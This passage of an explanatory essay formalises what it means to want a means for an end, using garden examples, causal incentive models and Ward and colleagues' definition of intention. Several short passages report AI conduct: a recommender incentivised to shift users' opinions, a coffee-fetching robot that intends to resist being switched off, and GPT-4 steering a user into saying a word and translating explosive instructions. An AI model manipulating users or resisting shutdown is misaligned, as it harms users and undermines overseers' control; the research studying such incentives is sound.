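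Baccelli does not think this rescues the idea that choices reveal beliefs. The cautious gardener's range of probabilities may reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as what she believes. And the problem remains unsolved for ordinary expected-utility maximisers, the agents for whom the lottery and state-level criteria are equivalent.

We could distinguish Ann from Beth by asking whether they would rather have 20 kg from a plot with fertiliser or 20 kg from one without. Only Beth would care which. But no choice of crop gives them that option, because the previous tenant has already either fertilised the plot or not. Ramsey imagined that we could offer people whole worlds if we had "the power of the Almighty" and could convince them of it. Jeffrey objected that convincing someone of this would drastically change the beliefs we were trying to measure. Bradley suggested asking people to choose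 as if the options were real, which is more practical, but then we have to rely on what Beth says she would choose.

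## Causal definitions of wanting X because it leads to Y

"The gardener wants fertiliser because it leads to a harvest" is a causal claim, and none of the criteria so far can express it. Jeffrey's desirabilities do not distinguish causes from signs, and the commenter's equation, P(C | X, Y) = P(C | Y), can hold even when X is an effect of Y.

### Fertiliser and bees

Suppose the gardener looks at one plot at a time and decides whether to swap her current plot for it. C is the event that she swaps. Y is whether the new plot is on track for a large harvest, which she can judge from the plants. Half the plots are on track, and she swaps for 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest.

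Half the plots have fertiliser, and it works. Of the fertilised plots, 80 per cent are heading for a large harvest, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Half the plots also have bees. The bees do nothing for the crop, but they gather where plants are thriving, so they visit 80 per cent of the plots that are heading for a large harvest and 20 per cent of the rest. With arrows from causes to effects, fertiliser is part of a *chain* and the bees are part of a *fork*:

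fertiliser → harvest → choice

bees ← harvest → choice

The two features produce identical data. For each, 40 per cent of plots have both the feature and a large harvest coming, 40 per cent have neither, 10 per cent have only the feature, and 10 per cent have only the large harvest coming. Once the harvest is known, neither feature gives any further information about the gardener's choice. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule that knowing the middle variable blocks both a chain and a fork. Telling the two features apart requires an intervention, such as spreading fertiliser or moving beehives. The table shows how often the gardener swaps.

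| | Fertiliser | Bees |
|---|---|---|
| Plots that happen to have it | 74% | 74% |
| Plots that happen not to | 26% | 26% |
| All plots, if someone adds it everywhere | 74% | 50% |
| All plots, if someone removes it everywhere | 26% | 50% |

If the gardener knows all this, she has a reason to buy fertiliser but no reason to buy a beehive. Everitt, Fox and colleagues likewise report in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that we can infer some incentives only from a causal model.

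### Holding the harvest fixed

Write do(X = x, Y = y) for an intervention that sets the fertiliser to x and the harvest to y. Then the gardener wants fertiliser only because it leads to the harvest if, by her own beliefs,

1. E[U | do(X = x, Y = y)] is the same for every x, whatever y is, and
2. setting X changes the probabilities of different harvests.

So with the harvest held fixed, changing the fertiliser makes no difference to her utility, but fertiliser does affect the harvest. (For her to want *more* fertiliser, the effect must also be one she likes.)

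We have to imagine someone setting the harvest, because comparing plots that happen to have the same harvest can mislead us. Suppose sun and fertiliser both increase the harvest, and the gardener also likes to sit in the sun. Among plots that yield 40 kg, those with more fertiliser tend to get less sun, so she likes them less even though she has nothing against fertiliser.

Payoff-irrelevance, discussed under independent attributes, is a different condition because it holds *everything* else fixed. Suppose fertiliser also brings flowers, which the gardener enjoys. Fertiliser is still payoff-irrelevant, since she doesn't care about it apart from its effects. But condition 1 fails, because more fertiliser means more flowers even when the harvest stays the same. It should fail, because she wants fertiliser partly for the flowers. If she enjoys the river view instead, she can still satisfy condition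 1, since fertiliser doesn't affect the view.

Condition 1 is arguably too strict when X has drawbacks of its own. A gardener who hates the smell of fertiliser fails it, but we would still say that she wants fertiliser only for the harvest. We could weaken the condition to require only that, with the harvest fixed, more fertiliser never makes her better off.

In a causal diagram, condition 1 holds if every directed path (one that follows the arrows) from X to utility passes through Y. Setting the harvest from outside cuts the arrows into it, so fertiliser can no longer affect utility. Condition 2 needs at least one directed path from X to Y.

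Condition 1 can also hold when some paths avoid Y, because their effects may cancel. If the flowers raise the gardener's utility by 2 and the smell lowers it by 2, changing the fertiliser while holding the harvest fixed leaves her utility unchanged, even though two paths avoid the harvest. The graph form is therefore sufficient for condition 1 but not necessary.

How much this matters depends on how common exact cancellation is. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, cites a result that variables connected in a graph are dependent in almost all models with that graph, so cancellation would be extremely unlikely if the numbers were arbitrary. But people sometimes arrange cancellation deliberately. For example, a site manager might set a rent discount for fertilised plots to exactly offset the smell.

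### Models with a decision in them

In the chain above, the gardener's choice came last. When she uses fertiliser to get a harvest, her choice comes first, so we need a model of what her decision leads to. Everitt and colleagues use *structural causal influence models*, which add decisions and utilities to an ordinary causal model. A small one for the gardener has these parts:

- The season is random. In three seasons out of ten the harvest is good whatever she does, in five it is good only with fertiliser, and in two it is poor whatever she does.
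- She decides whether to order fertiliser, and the plot has fertiliser if she does.
- The harvest depends on the fertiliser and the season.
- There is a smell if there is fertiliser.
- Her utility is 1 for a good harvest and 0 for a poor one, minus 0.1 if there is a smell.

The decision has no rule until we add a policy. All the randomness is in the season, so the season and the policy together determine everything else. We can therefore ask what would have happened in the same season if she had decided differently. If she orders fertiliser, her expected utility is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and if she doesn't, it is 0.3, so the optimal policy is to order it.

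Now imagine that she orders fertiliser, but one variable behaves as if she had not. Write X_d for the value that X would take under decision d, and U_{X_d} for her utility when X takes that value and her actual decision has all its other effects. Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* on X as a situation in which, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U] for some decision d,

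where both expectations take into account what the agent knows when deciding.

| Variable that behaves as if she had not ordered | Expected utility | Incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | |
| Fertiliser | 0.3 | yes |
| Harvest | 0.2 | yes |
| Smell | 0.8 | yes |
| Season | 0.7 | no |

The gardener would love to control the season, but her decision has no effect on it. This matters because, as *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains, an earlier definition would have given a chess program an incentive to control whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if the program had no way to bring that about.

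Despite its name, an instrumental control incentive does not distinguish means from ends. The gardener has one on the fertiliser, which is a means, on the harvest, which is her end, and even on the smell, which she dislikes. To show that she wants fertiliser *for the harvest*, we still need something like the condition that holds the harvest fixed.

A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to utility that passes through X. Without such a path, the decision cannot affect utility through X, so we can rule out the incentive without knowing any of the numbers. If the path exists, at least one choice of numbers produces the incentive, but others may not. Carey notes that nobody has yet established how often the incentive is present when the diagram allows it.

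Everitt and colleagues apply this to a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts it chooses affect users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. Designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of users' preferences. Changing users' real opinions would then not increase its reward, provided the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts on those opinions. The system might still change opinions as a side effect, which Carey covers with a separate concept, the impact incentive.

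### Intending an outcome

An incentive depends on what an optimal policy would do, but we often want to know why a particular agent did something. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention to answer that question. Under the first version of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good were it also guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow.

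In another example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would not want to burn the garage down, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows it will happen.

This version fails when someone acts for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get the tax deduction. Each of these benefits is worth 4 to her, and the gift costs her 5. She also gets the charity's newsletter, a side effect worth nothing to her. Giving is then worth 12 − 5 = 7, and keeping the money is worth 0. If we guarantee her any one of the benefits without the gift, keeping the money is worth only 4, so she would still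 give. Under this version, she would therefore intend none of the three.

Guaranteeing any two benefits makes keeping the money worth 8, which is enough. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that would be enough together. But this alone would count side effects as intended, because two benefits plus the newsletter are also enough, and so are Bob's insurance money plus the destruction of Alice's car. So they add a minimality condition that no smaller part of the set would be enough. Each of these sets is still enough without the newsletter or the destruction of the car, so neither is intended. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to a minimal pair, so she intends all three.

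Ward and colleagues apply the same idea to luck. In three seasons out of ten, our gardener gets a good harvest whatever she does, and it would be odd to say that she intentionally caused it. Their final definition therefore guarantees outcomes only in particular *settings*, meaning particular ways for the random variables to turn out. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if the outcome and setting belong to a minimal collection S for which some alternative policy π′ satisfies

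E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with everything in S fixed as it would be under π].

A minimal collection never includes seasons when the harvest would be good anyway, because guaranteeing a good harvest in those seasons changes nothing. The gardener intentionally causes a good harvest only in the five seasons when the harvest is good only because of the fertiliser.

She also intends the plot to have fertiliser, because if someone else were going to spread it, not ordering any would be just as good. She does not intend the smell, because if the plot were going to smell anyway, not ordering fertiliser would be worth 0.2, far less than 0.7.

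The definition therefore treats the fertiliser and the harvest alike. Ward and colleagues see this as an advantage, because they want the definition to imply that an agent that intends an end also intends the necessary means. In their example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, operate the espresso machine and resist being switched off. To identify the end, we can suppose the harvest is guaranteed and ask whether the gardener still has a reason to order fertiliser, as someone who loves spreading it would.

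### What the theorems establish

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. So an agent cannot intend what it believes it cannot influence. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner lacks this property. Suppose a video recommender earns reward for viewing time, and users sometimes fall asleep with the app running. If users falling asleep is the best outcome for the recommender, the earlier definition implies that it intends people to watch only when they fall asleep, even though it cannot influence whether they do.

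Two further theorems connect intention to the causal diagram:

- Soundness: if an agent intentionally causes an outcome of a variable, there is a directed path from its decision to utility through that variable.
- Completeness: for any diagram with such a path, there are functions and probabilities for which the agent intentionally causes an outcome of that variable.

The proof of soundness uses minimality. If the decision cannot affect a variable, or the variable cannot affect utility, then fixing that variable at the value it would take under π does not change utility, so no minimal collection includes it. To prove completeness, we can make each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that utility depends only on the decision, and only through the variable in question.

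This is the same graphical criterion as for an instrumental control incentive, but the two concepts are not equivalent. In the earlier example, the gardener has an incentive on the smell but does not intend it. The incentive exists because its definition requires only that utility would change, and here it would improve.

Someone can also intend an outcome without having the corresponding incentive. Ignoring the smell, suppose the gardener has a 0.8 chance of a good harvest from fertilised potatoes, 0.3 from unfertilised potatoes, and 0.8 from beans, with or without fertiliser. Growing beans is an optimal policy, and fertiliser makes no difference under it. The definition requires an incentive under *every* optimal policy, so there is no incentive on fertiliser. But if she chose fertilised potatoes over unfertilised ones, it was because of the fertiliser.

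An agent's intentions and incentives can also differ when its beliefs are wrong or incomplete. Carey points out that we assess intentions in a model of what the agent believes, and incentives in a model of how things are. If a dishonest shop sells the gardener sand as fertiliser, she may spread it intending to get a good harvest, although she has no incentive to do so on the real plot. A gardener who has never heard of fertiliser may have an incentive to use it but no intention to.

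Carey also gives a subtractive version of the definition of intention. Ward and colleagues add an effect to the alternative policy and ask whether that policy becomes as good as the chosen one. Carey instead removes an effect from the chosen policy and asks whether that policy becomes as bad as the alternative. Suppose seeds need both warmth and water, and a gardener moves them into a greenhouse that provides both. Leaving the seeds outside would be as good only if we guaranteed warmth and water together, whereas removing either one from the greenhouse would eliminate its advantage. Under either definition, she intends both effects. Carey considers the subtractive version closer to an instrumental control incentive and proves that both versions have the same graphical criterion.

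### Inferring intentions from behaviour

We usually can't inspect an agent's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. It treats the agent as a *policy oracle*, a rule that gives the policy the agent would adopt after each possible intervention in its environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when we guarantee that outcome, again with minimality conditions. If the gardener stops ordering fertiliser once a good harvest is certain, we can infer that she ordered it to get a good harvest.

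They prove that this agrees with the original definition under two assumptions. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it maximises expected utility after every possible intervention. It must also choose its original policy over an alternative only when the original is strictly better.

The first assumption ensures that a change in behaviour is evidence of intention. Guaranteeing outcomes that the original policy would produce anyway does not make that policy worse. So if an optimal agent switches to an alternative, the alternative must have become at least as good, as the original definition requires. The second assumption deals with ties. After we guaranteed the harvest, a gardener who didn't mind the smell might keep ordering free fertiliser out of habit. Ordering and not ordering would be equally good, so she would have no reason to change, and we would miss her intention.

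These assumptions are demanding, and the behavioural definition can apply to systems that fall far short of them. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that anything that adapts to interventions may count as having intentions under this definition. A sprinkler that switches off when the soil is wet would presumably qualify. They argue that the definition is more appropriate the better we can describe a system as maximising utility.

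A related doubt is whether the system has any beliefs about what its actions lead to. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers R. A. Duff's legal definition of intention, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about and act because of that belief. Model-free agents learn which actions tend to earn reward without learning a model of their environment, so it may be a stretch to credit them with such beliefs. But Ward and colleagues cite a result that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it adapts well enough to interventions.

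### GPT-4 and the guaranteed outcome

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural definition on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and on an agent trained on the video game CoinRun. They gave GPT-4 a prompt, then added words that guaranteed an outcome and checked whether the meaning of its response changed.

In the first demonstration, a user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When he adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin unless he is allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him to seek medical help.

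They then instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, GPT-4 agreed that it was a great choice. If he suggested an apple, it kept hinting at bananas, so it did not intend to make him say "apple". In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would only say "banana" after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered him towards "monkey", then towards "banana" once he had said it. It therefore treated the first word as a means to the second, and its written reasoning described the plan in the same way.

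In the last demonstration, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When he added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Read naively, the definition wrongly implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions in order to teach him to make explosives, because it refused once he already had that knowledge.

Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. They compare this to a case from the philosophical literature, in which a man on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. On this explanation, the definition gives the wrong answer because the experimenters had the wrong model of what GPT-4 believed. Alternatively,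 GPT-4 may have known what it was translating, but the explicit mention of C-4 made it give more weight to being harmless and less to being helpful. They allow that teaching the user may have been intentional in that case.

Even on the second explanation, the refusal is poor evidence of such an intention. If GPT-4 had wanted to teach the user to make C-4, learning that he already knew how would have made the translation pointless, but not objectionable. The added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and named an explosive, so either could have caused the refusal. A natural control would be to mention C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the user's knowledge would not explain the refusal.

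This problem applies to chatbots in general, because the experimenter can guarantee an outcome only by telling the model about it, and the message may convey other information. For example, the news about the ambulance implies that the user has already followed the standard advice. The demonstrations are also individual conversations, so they don't show how consistently GPT-4 behaved this way.

### Choosing the model

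All these definitions depend on which variables the modeller includes and what they count as the agent's utility. Carey gives an example, credited to Paul Christiano, where that choice determines the answer. A Q-learner is a program that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring, then picks the action with the highest estimate. If we model it as maximising reward, its action affects the next state of the environment, which affects the reward, so it has an instrumental control incentive on that state. But we could also model it as maximising its own estimate, which depends only on the current state and the action. The next state is then a side effect and the incentive disappears, although the program is the same.

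*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a similar objection to causal definitions of goals. Even if we agree on what cheese is and have a provisional concept of intention, we still have to decide what counts as a mouse *wanting* cheese. For a gardener, we would have to decide whether Y is the weight of the harvest, its flavour or the pleasure of eating it. But this choice need not be arbitrary, because the three options lead to different predictions about what she would do if we guaranteed her one and not the others.

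Researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the formal definition of intention as an open problem, and cites a textbook by Shoham and Leyton-Brown that called the attempt "the road to hell". Others have begun to use Ward and colleagues' definition for new purposes. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls it behavioural rather than mentalistic, and assesses intention at the level of design. An outcome is then intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's structure. This may help hold developers responsible, but it replaces the agent's reasons with theirs. For example, a company might build a gardening robot to produce large harvests, but the robot might learn to spread fertiliser whether or not anything grows.

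## Wanting X only for Y and Y only for X

The graph version of the causal definition rules out a circular agent, one that wants fertiliser only for the harvest and the harvest only for fertiliser. Every directed path from fertiliser to utility would have to pass through the harvest, and every directed path from the harvest to utility would have to pass through fertiliser. A path from either feature to utility would therefore have to return to where it started, which these causal diagrams don't allow. So neither feature has a path to utility, and neither affects it.

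The commenter's equation has no arrows, so an agent can satisfy it in both directions. But on most sites, she can do so only by ignoring both features.

### Following the pairs that occur together

Suppose someone offers the gardener a new plot in exchange for her own, and C is the event that she takes it. X is the fertiliser on the new plot and Y is the harvest she predicts. The two-way criterion requires that

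P(C | x, y) = P(C | y) and P(C | x, y) = P(C | x)

for every x and y that can occur together. The left-hand sides are the same, so P(C | x) = P(C | y) for every such pair.

On a small site, we can draw all the pairs. Each line below joins an amount of fertiliser to a harvest that some plot combines it with:

10 kg — 1 sack — 20 kg — 2 sacks

30 kg — 3 sacks — 40 kg — 4 sacks

This is a *bipartite graph*, meaning that each line joins a value of one feature to a value of the other. The probability that she takes the plot is the same at both ends of each line, so it is the same throughout each row. She could take 10 per cent of the plots in the top row and 90 per cent in the bottom row and still satisfy both equations.

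Now add a single sunny plot that yields 30 kg with only 2 sacks. It joins the two rows:

10 kg — 1 sack — 20 kg — 2 sacks — 30 kg — 3 sacks — 40 kg — 4 sacks

A gardener who satisfies both equations must now take every plot equally often, even if she comes across the sunny one only once in a million offers. If she took it 90 per cent of the time because of its harvest, her choices among plots with 2 sacks would depend on harvest. If she took it 10 per cent of the time because it has so little fertiliser, her choices among plots that yield 30 kg would depend on fertiliser. Any rate in between would violate both equations.

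Before the sunny plot appeared, one could work out a plot's row from either its fertiliser or its harvest alone. The row is the *common part* of X and Y, the most detailed variable that one can compute from either feature alone. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) defines it as a label for the connected piece of the graph that a pair belongs to. In general, if both equations hold, C is independent of X and Y together given their common part. Information theorists sometimes call this result the *double Markov property*, as Boege (2025) notes in *On the Intersection and Composition Properties of Conditional Independence*. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, proves it by following the lines of the graph, as we did here.

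The converse also holds. If her choice depends only on the row, then once either feature is known, the other adds no information about her choice. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence* (2026) treats the theorem as a known "if and only if" result.

When the whole graph is connected, the common part is a constant, and the two equations together imply that C is independent of both features. Statisticians call this implication the *intersection property*. They often guarantee it by assuming that every combination of values has nonzero probability, but Boege explains that a connected graph is enough. If X and Y have only two values each, the property can fail only when each determines the other, as on the site where the plot with more fertiliser always had the larger predicted harvest.

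Peters (2018), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, gives a similar condition for quantities that vary continuously. In one of his examples, put in terms of the garden, every plot has between 1 and 2 units of fertiliser more than average or between 1 and 2 units less. The harvest differs from its own average by the same number, give or take 0.3, and the choice depends only on whether the harvest is above or below average. Both equations hold, and the data fit two different causal stories equally well:

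fertiliser → harvest → choice

choice ← fertiliser → harvest

Peters knew of no way to tell from observation alone which was right. If fertiliser instead varied over the whole range from 2 units below average to 2 above, the two clusters would merge and the intersection property would hold.

The two-way criterion is therefore a poor test for circular wants. A gardener who insists only on at least 25 kg satisfies both equations on the site with two rows, although her wants are not circular. Once the sunny plot exists, she fails the criterion even though her wants haven't changed, because she takes that plot and turns down the other plots with 2 sacks.

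### Why "perfect mutual information" is the wrong description

The commenter who proposed the equations concluded that P(C | X) = P(C | Y), which is right for pairs that occur together, and called this "perfect mutual information" between X and Y about the choice. *Mutual information* measures how much one learns about one variable, on average, from observing another. One bit is the amount learned from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.

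The phrase is correct if it means that fertiliser and harvest are equally informative about the choice, though on a connected site this is because neither is informative at all. X and Y don't have to be highly informative about each other, so the phrase is wrong if it means that they do. What matters is their common part, and *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) points out that two highly correlated variables can have no common part.

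Suppose again that X is only which plot has more fertiliser, and Y is only which plot has the larger predicted harvest. For both X and Y, each plot is the answer half the time, and the two answers differ in 1 per cent of pairs. Their mutual information is then 0.92 bits, close to the maximum of 1. But all four combinations occur, so the graph is connected and the common part contains no information.

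Perfect mutual information isn't necessary either. If the six combinations on the site with two rows are equally likely, fertiliser and harvest share 1.25 bits, although specifying either one completely takes 1.92 bits. The row accounts for exactly 1 of the shared bits, and her choice can depend on the row. According to *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs*, the information in the common part never exceeds the mutual information, and equals it only when the common part screens off one variable from the other. The row doesn't screen off fertiliser from harvest, because fertiliser still helps to predict the harvest within a row.

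The theorem also requires the equations to hold exactly. Suppose, as before, that X and Y disagree on 1 per cent of pairs, and that the gardener always takes the larger predicted harvest. X then adds no information about her choice once we know Y, and Y adds only 0.08 bits once we know X, because the two nearly always agree. She comes close to satisfying both equations, even though her choice depends entirely on the harvest. A record of a hundred choices also has a 37 per cent chance of containing no pair where X and Y disagree, in which case she would appear to satisfy both equations exactly.

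If the two conditions hold only approximately, we therefore can't conclude that she almost ignores both features, or that her reasons are almost circular. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, a forum post, calls a variable that satisfies the same two conditions exactly a "redund". It describes the exact conditions as too restrictive to be very useful in practice and poses the question of what holds when they are only approximately true.

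### Two values that depend on each other

So far X and Y have described a single plot at a single time, but the loop in the computer game happens over time. Similarly, the gardener might use this year's fertiliser to grow vegetables, then sell them to buy next year's fertiliser. How much is a sack of fertiliser worth to her if she values it only for the vegetables it will grow, and how much is a crate of vegetables worth if she values it only for the fertiliser it will buy?

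Let v(X) be the value of a sack and v(Y) the value of a crate. A sack produces *a* crates, and a crate buys *b* sacks. She discounts each step by a factor γ between 0 and 1, because she would rather have things sooner. Then

v(X) = γa · v(Y) and v(Y) = γb · v(X).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives v(X) = γ²ab · v(X). Unless γ²ab is exactly 1, both values must be zero, and a gardener with these values has no reason to garden.

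If γ = 0.8 and *a* = *b* = 1.25, then γ²ab = 1 and the equations only require the two values to be equal. Both could be 1, a million or −1. If both are −1, the gardener dreads fertiliser because it leads to vegetables, and dreads vegetables because they lead to fertiliser. So even in this special case, the equations don't determine whether she wants either of them.

An agent might not solve the equations directly, but start with a guess and keep revising it. Suppose the gardener starts by valuing a sack and a crate at 1 each. In each round, she works out a new value for both from the old value of the other. With γ = 0.8, her estimates change as follows:

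| Crates per sack, and sacks per crate | Each round multiplies both values by | Value after 10 rounds | Value after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 9,100 |

In the first case she gradually loses interest. In the last case zero is still the only solution, but her estimates keep moving away from it. The middle case depends on a precise balance. If *a* and *b* were both 1.24, her estimates would fall to about 0.0003 after a thousand rounds, and if they were both 1.26, her estimates would rise to about 2,900.

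Even when γ²ab is 1, the estimates may not settle. Suppose a sack produces 2.5 crates and a crate buys 0.625 sacks. The equations then require a sack to be worth twice as much as a crate. If she starts by valuing both at 1 and revises them together, she gets 2 and 0.5, then 1 and 1 again, and keeps alternating between these two pairs. If she revises the sack first and uses the new figure for the crate, she reaches 2 and 1 immediately and stays there.

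The situation is very different if she likes vegetables even slightly for their own sake. If each crate gives her a small amount of utility *u* directly, the second equation becomes v(Y) = u + γb · v(X), and the solution is

v(Y) = u / (1 − γ²ab), provided γ²ab is less than 1.

When *a* and *b* are 1.24, a crate is worth about 63 times *u*. More than 98 per cent of its value comes from the loop, but without the remaining part it would be worth nothing. If asked why she wants the crate, this gardener might well give circular reasons and not think to mention that she likes vegetables. The RuneScape player who later decided that he had been playing for fun may have been in a similar position.

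### Attempts to build a circular agent

One reply to the RuneScape question proposed a program that searches through possible futures, as a chess program does. It would value X by the discounted value of the extra Y that X leads to, compared with a baseline amount of X. It would value Y in the same way, by the extra X that Y leads to, and choose actions that make the sum of the two values large.

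This generalises the equations above, so it has the same problem. A practical search has to stop after some number of steps, and the program needs a value for the states where it stops. If that value is zero, all earlier states are worth zero too. If the program instead counts each remaining unit of X or Y as worth 1, it has a goal, but it in effect values X and Y for their own sake at the end of the search.

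The proposal also calculates each value assuming that the program keeps following its actual policy. A gardener who never spreads fertiliser gets no vegetables from an extra sack, so she correctly values the sack at zero and has no reason to start spreading it. Doing nothing is therefore consistent with the proposal.

Another reply agreed that a perfectly rational circular agent should not exist, but suggested that an imperfect one might. It would roughly estimate each thing's value, then raise or lower that estimate depending on whether the thing helped it get other things it valued. It could then go on valuing X for helping it get Y, and Y for helping it get X, indefinitely.

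The table shows that this works indefinitely only when the loop is exactly balanced, but it can last a long time if the agent revises its estimates slowly. If the gardener moves her estimates 1 per cent of the way towards the new figures each round, they take about 350 rounds to halve even in the first case. With one round a year, she would want fertiliser and vegetables for the sake of each other all her life. This seems to be the most realistic form of circular agent, although her initial estimates would have come from outside the loop.

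She could also rescale her estimates after each round so that they always add up to the same total, which would keep them from shrinking toward zero or growing without limit. But the total would then determine, as a terminal value normally does, how much effort she was willing to put into the loop instead of, say, taking a nap.

Another suggestion was that the agent values the actions of turning X into Y and Y into X. This is coherent, and from the outside it could look just like a circular want, but such an agent values the two activities as ends. A gardener like this enjoys growing and trading, and would be disappointed if a machine took over both, even if she ended up with more sacks and crates.

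### Whether means need ends

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a chain of means has to stop somewhere, because if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would go on to infinity and our desire would be "empty and vain".

We can test this with the same kind of equation. Imagine an endless chain of different things, each wanted only for the next and worth 0.8 times as much. If the first is worth 1, the second is worth 1.25, the third about 1.56, and so on. These values are consistent, but they grow without limit. If nothing can be worth more than some maximum, the first is worth at most 0.8 times that maximum, at most 0.8² times it, and so on, so it must be worth zero. Aristotle's conclusion follows if the agent discounts and there is a limit to how valuable anything can be. A loop of means is harder to sustain than an endless chain because it keeps returning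 to the same few values, so they can't grow without limit.

Even if every chain has an end, different chains may have different ends, so the argument can't establish that an agent cares about only one thing. Aristotle himself allows for several ends. He also thinks that we choose honour and pleasure both for themselves and for the sake of happiness.

Later philosophers have mostly discussed the parallel argument that derived goodness has to come from something good in its own right. Monroe Beardsley rejected this argument in 1965. According to *Pleasure and Intrinsic Goodness* (Conee 1980), Beardsley saw no contradiction in saying that some things have instrumental value and nothing has intrinsic value. He defined instrumental value as leading to something that has value of either kind. His example was health. Illness creates problems and makes them harder to solve, so we can see that health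 is useful without first identifying anything that is good in itself.

Beardsley argued that all value is extrinsic. He thought that even if something had intrinsic value, we could not know that it did, so its intrinsic value could play no part in our reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this would not show that nothing has intrinsic value, let alone that nothing could.

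Conee thinks Beardsley is right about most kinds of instrumental value. An inoculation against a dreadful disease is useful even if nothing good in itself ever happens, because it prevents something bad. But Conee argues that things that help to bring about something positively worthwhile, rather than prevent something bad, do require an intrinsic good. If there were none, each worthwhile thing would owe its value to its effects, and when we add up the value in the world, we should count that value only once, as belonging to the effects. But those effects would owe their value to further effects, so no value would be left after we removed all the double counting.

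By this reasoning, even the perfectly balanced loop of sacks and crates is worthless, although the equations allow it to have a positive value. A defender of the loop could object that the bookkeeping was bound to give zero, because it always assigns the value to a later item and an endless series always has a later item.

Either way, the argument concerns goodness, and people can want things that are not good. Tanner (2007), in *Intrinsic Value and the Argument from Regress*, draws the weaker conclusion that our thinking about moral value needs the *idea* of intrinsic value, whether or not anything has it. Paul Taylor, whom Conee also discusses, thought that a world in which all value was extrinsic would be consistent. It would contain people who knew how to get things done but had no reason to do one thing rather than another. A gardener whose sacks and crates are both worth zero fits this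 description.

### Doubts about the distinction

Some people would reject the question because they doubt that goals divide neatly into means and ends. The philosopher John Dewey held that an end in one context is a means in another. A more recent version of this doubt compares goals to genes. The genes for chlorophyll came early, and so much else in plants has come to depend on them that they are hard to replace. Plants have kept them for so long that many other genes now seem to exist in order to pass them on, although evolution doesn't favor chlorophyll for its own sake. Similarly, a person might start with a few simple wants, adopt strategies for satisfying them, and keep the strategies until they become wants too. On this view, we should ask which goals can overrule which others, and which are easiest to give up.

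Means can turn into ends, which could explain how a loop gets started. A gardener who began using fertiliser for the sake of vegetables might come to enjoy using it, and then grow more vegetables partly to pay for it. But by then she also wants fertiliser for its own sake, so the loop is no longer purely instrumental. The distinction between wanting fertiliser for itself and wanting it for vegetables still predicts how much of her interest would survive learning that it doesn't work. Means don't always turn into ends, since plenty of people do a job for the money for decades without coming to love it.

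In January 2025, some AI safety researchers suggested that an AI system might have only instrumental goals, with no terminal goal behind them. Someone who fetches fertiliser as one step in a larger plan will try not to break the tools or trample the seedlings on the way, because other steps depend on them. If several people share the plan, she will also put things back where the others can find them. Similarly, the AI system would protect the resources that most plans need, stay out of other agents' way and keep its own behaviour easy to predict. The researchers presented this as a research direction and had not yet worked out the mathematics.

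In the garden, this would be a helper who keeps the shared shed stocked and tidy for whoever needs it, without caring what anyone grows. Her values need not collapse to zero, because they don't form a closed loop. A sack is worth something to her because it would help with many of the things other people might want. In the equations, this outside contribution would take the place of *u*. Being useful to others could then be called her terminal goal, and mathematically it plays that role, but it is an unusual one because its content depends on what everyone else is trying to do.

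## Experiments that separate a means from an end

A gardener may spread fertiliser for the harvest or because she enjoys spreading it. We can't tell which by watching her without intervening, since she does the same thing either way, but an experimenter can find out in three ways. The first is to make the harvest worthless to her, for example by filling her cellar with vegetables beforehand. The second is to cut the link between fertiliser and harvest by replacing the fertiliser with sand and telling her so. The third is to supply the harvest without the fertiliser. Ward and colleagues use this third method in their behavioural definition of intention, where they guarantee an outcome.

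These manipulations can give different results. Suppose a third gardener has no interest in eating vegetables and wants a large crop on her plot to impress the neighbours.

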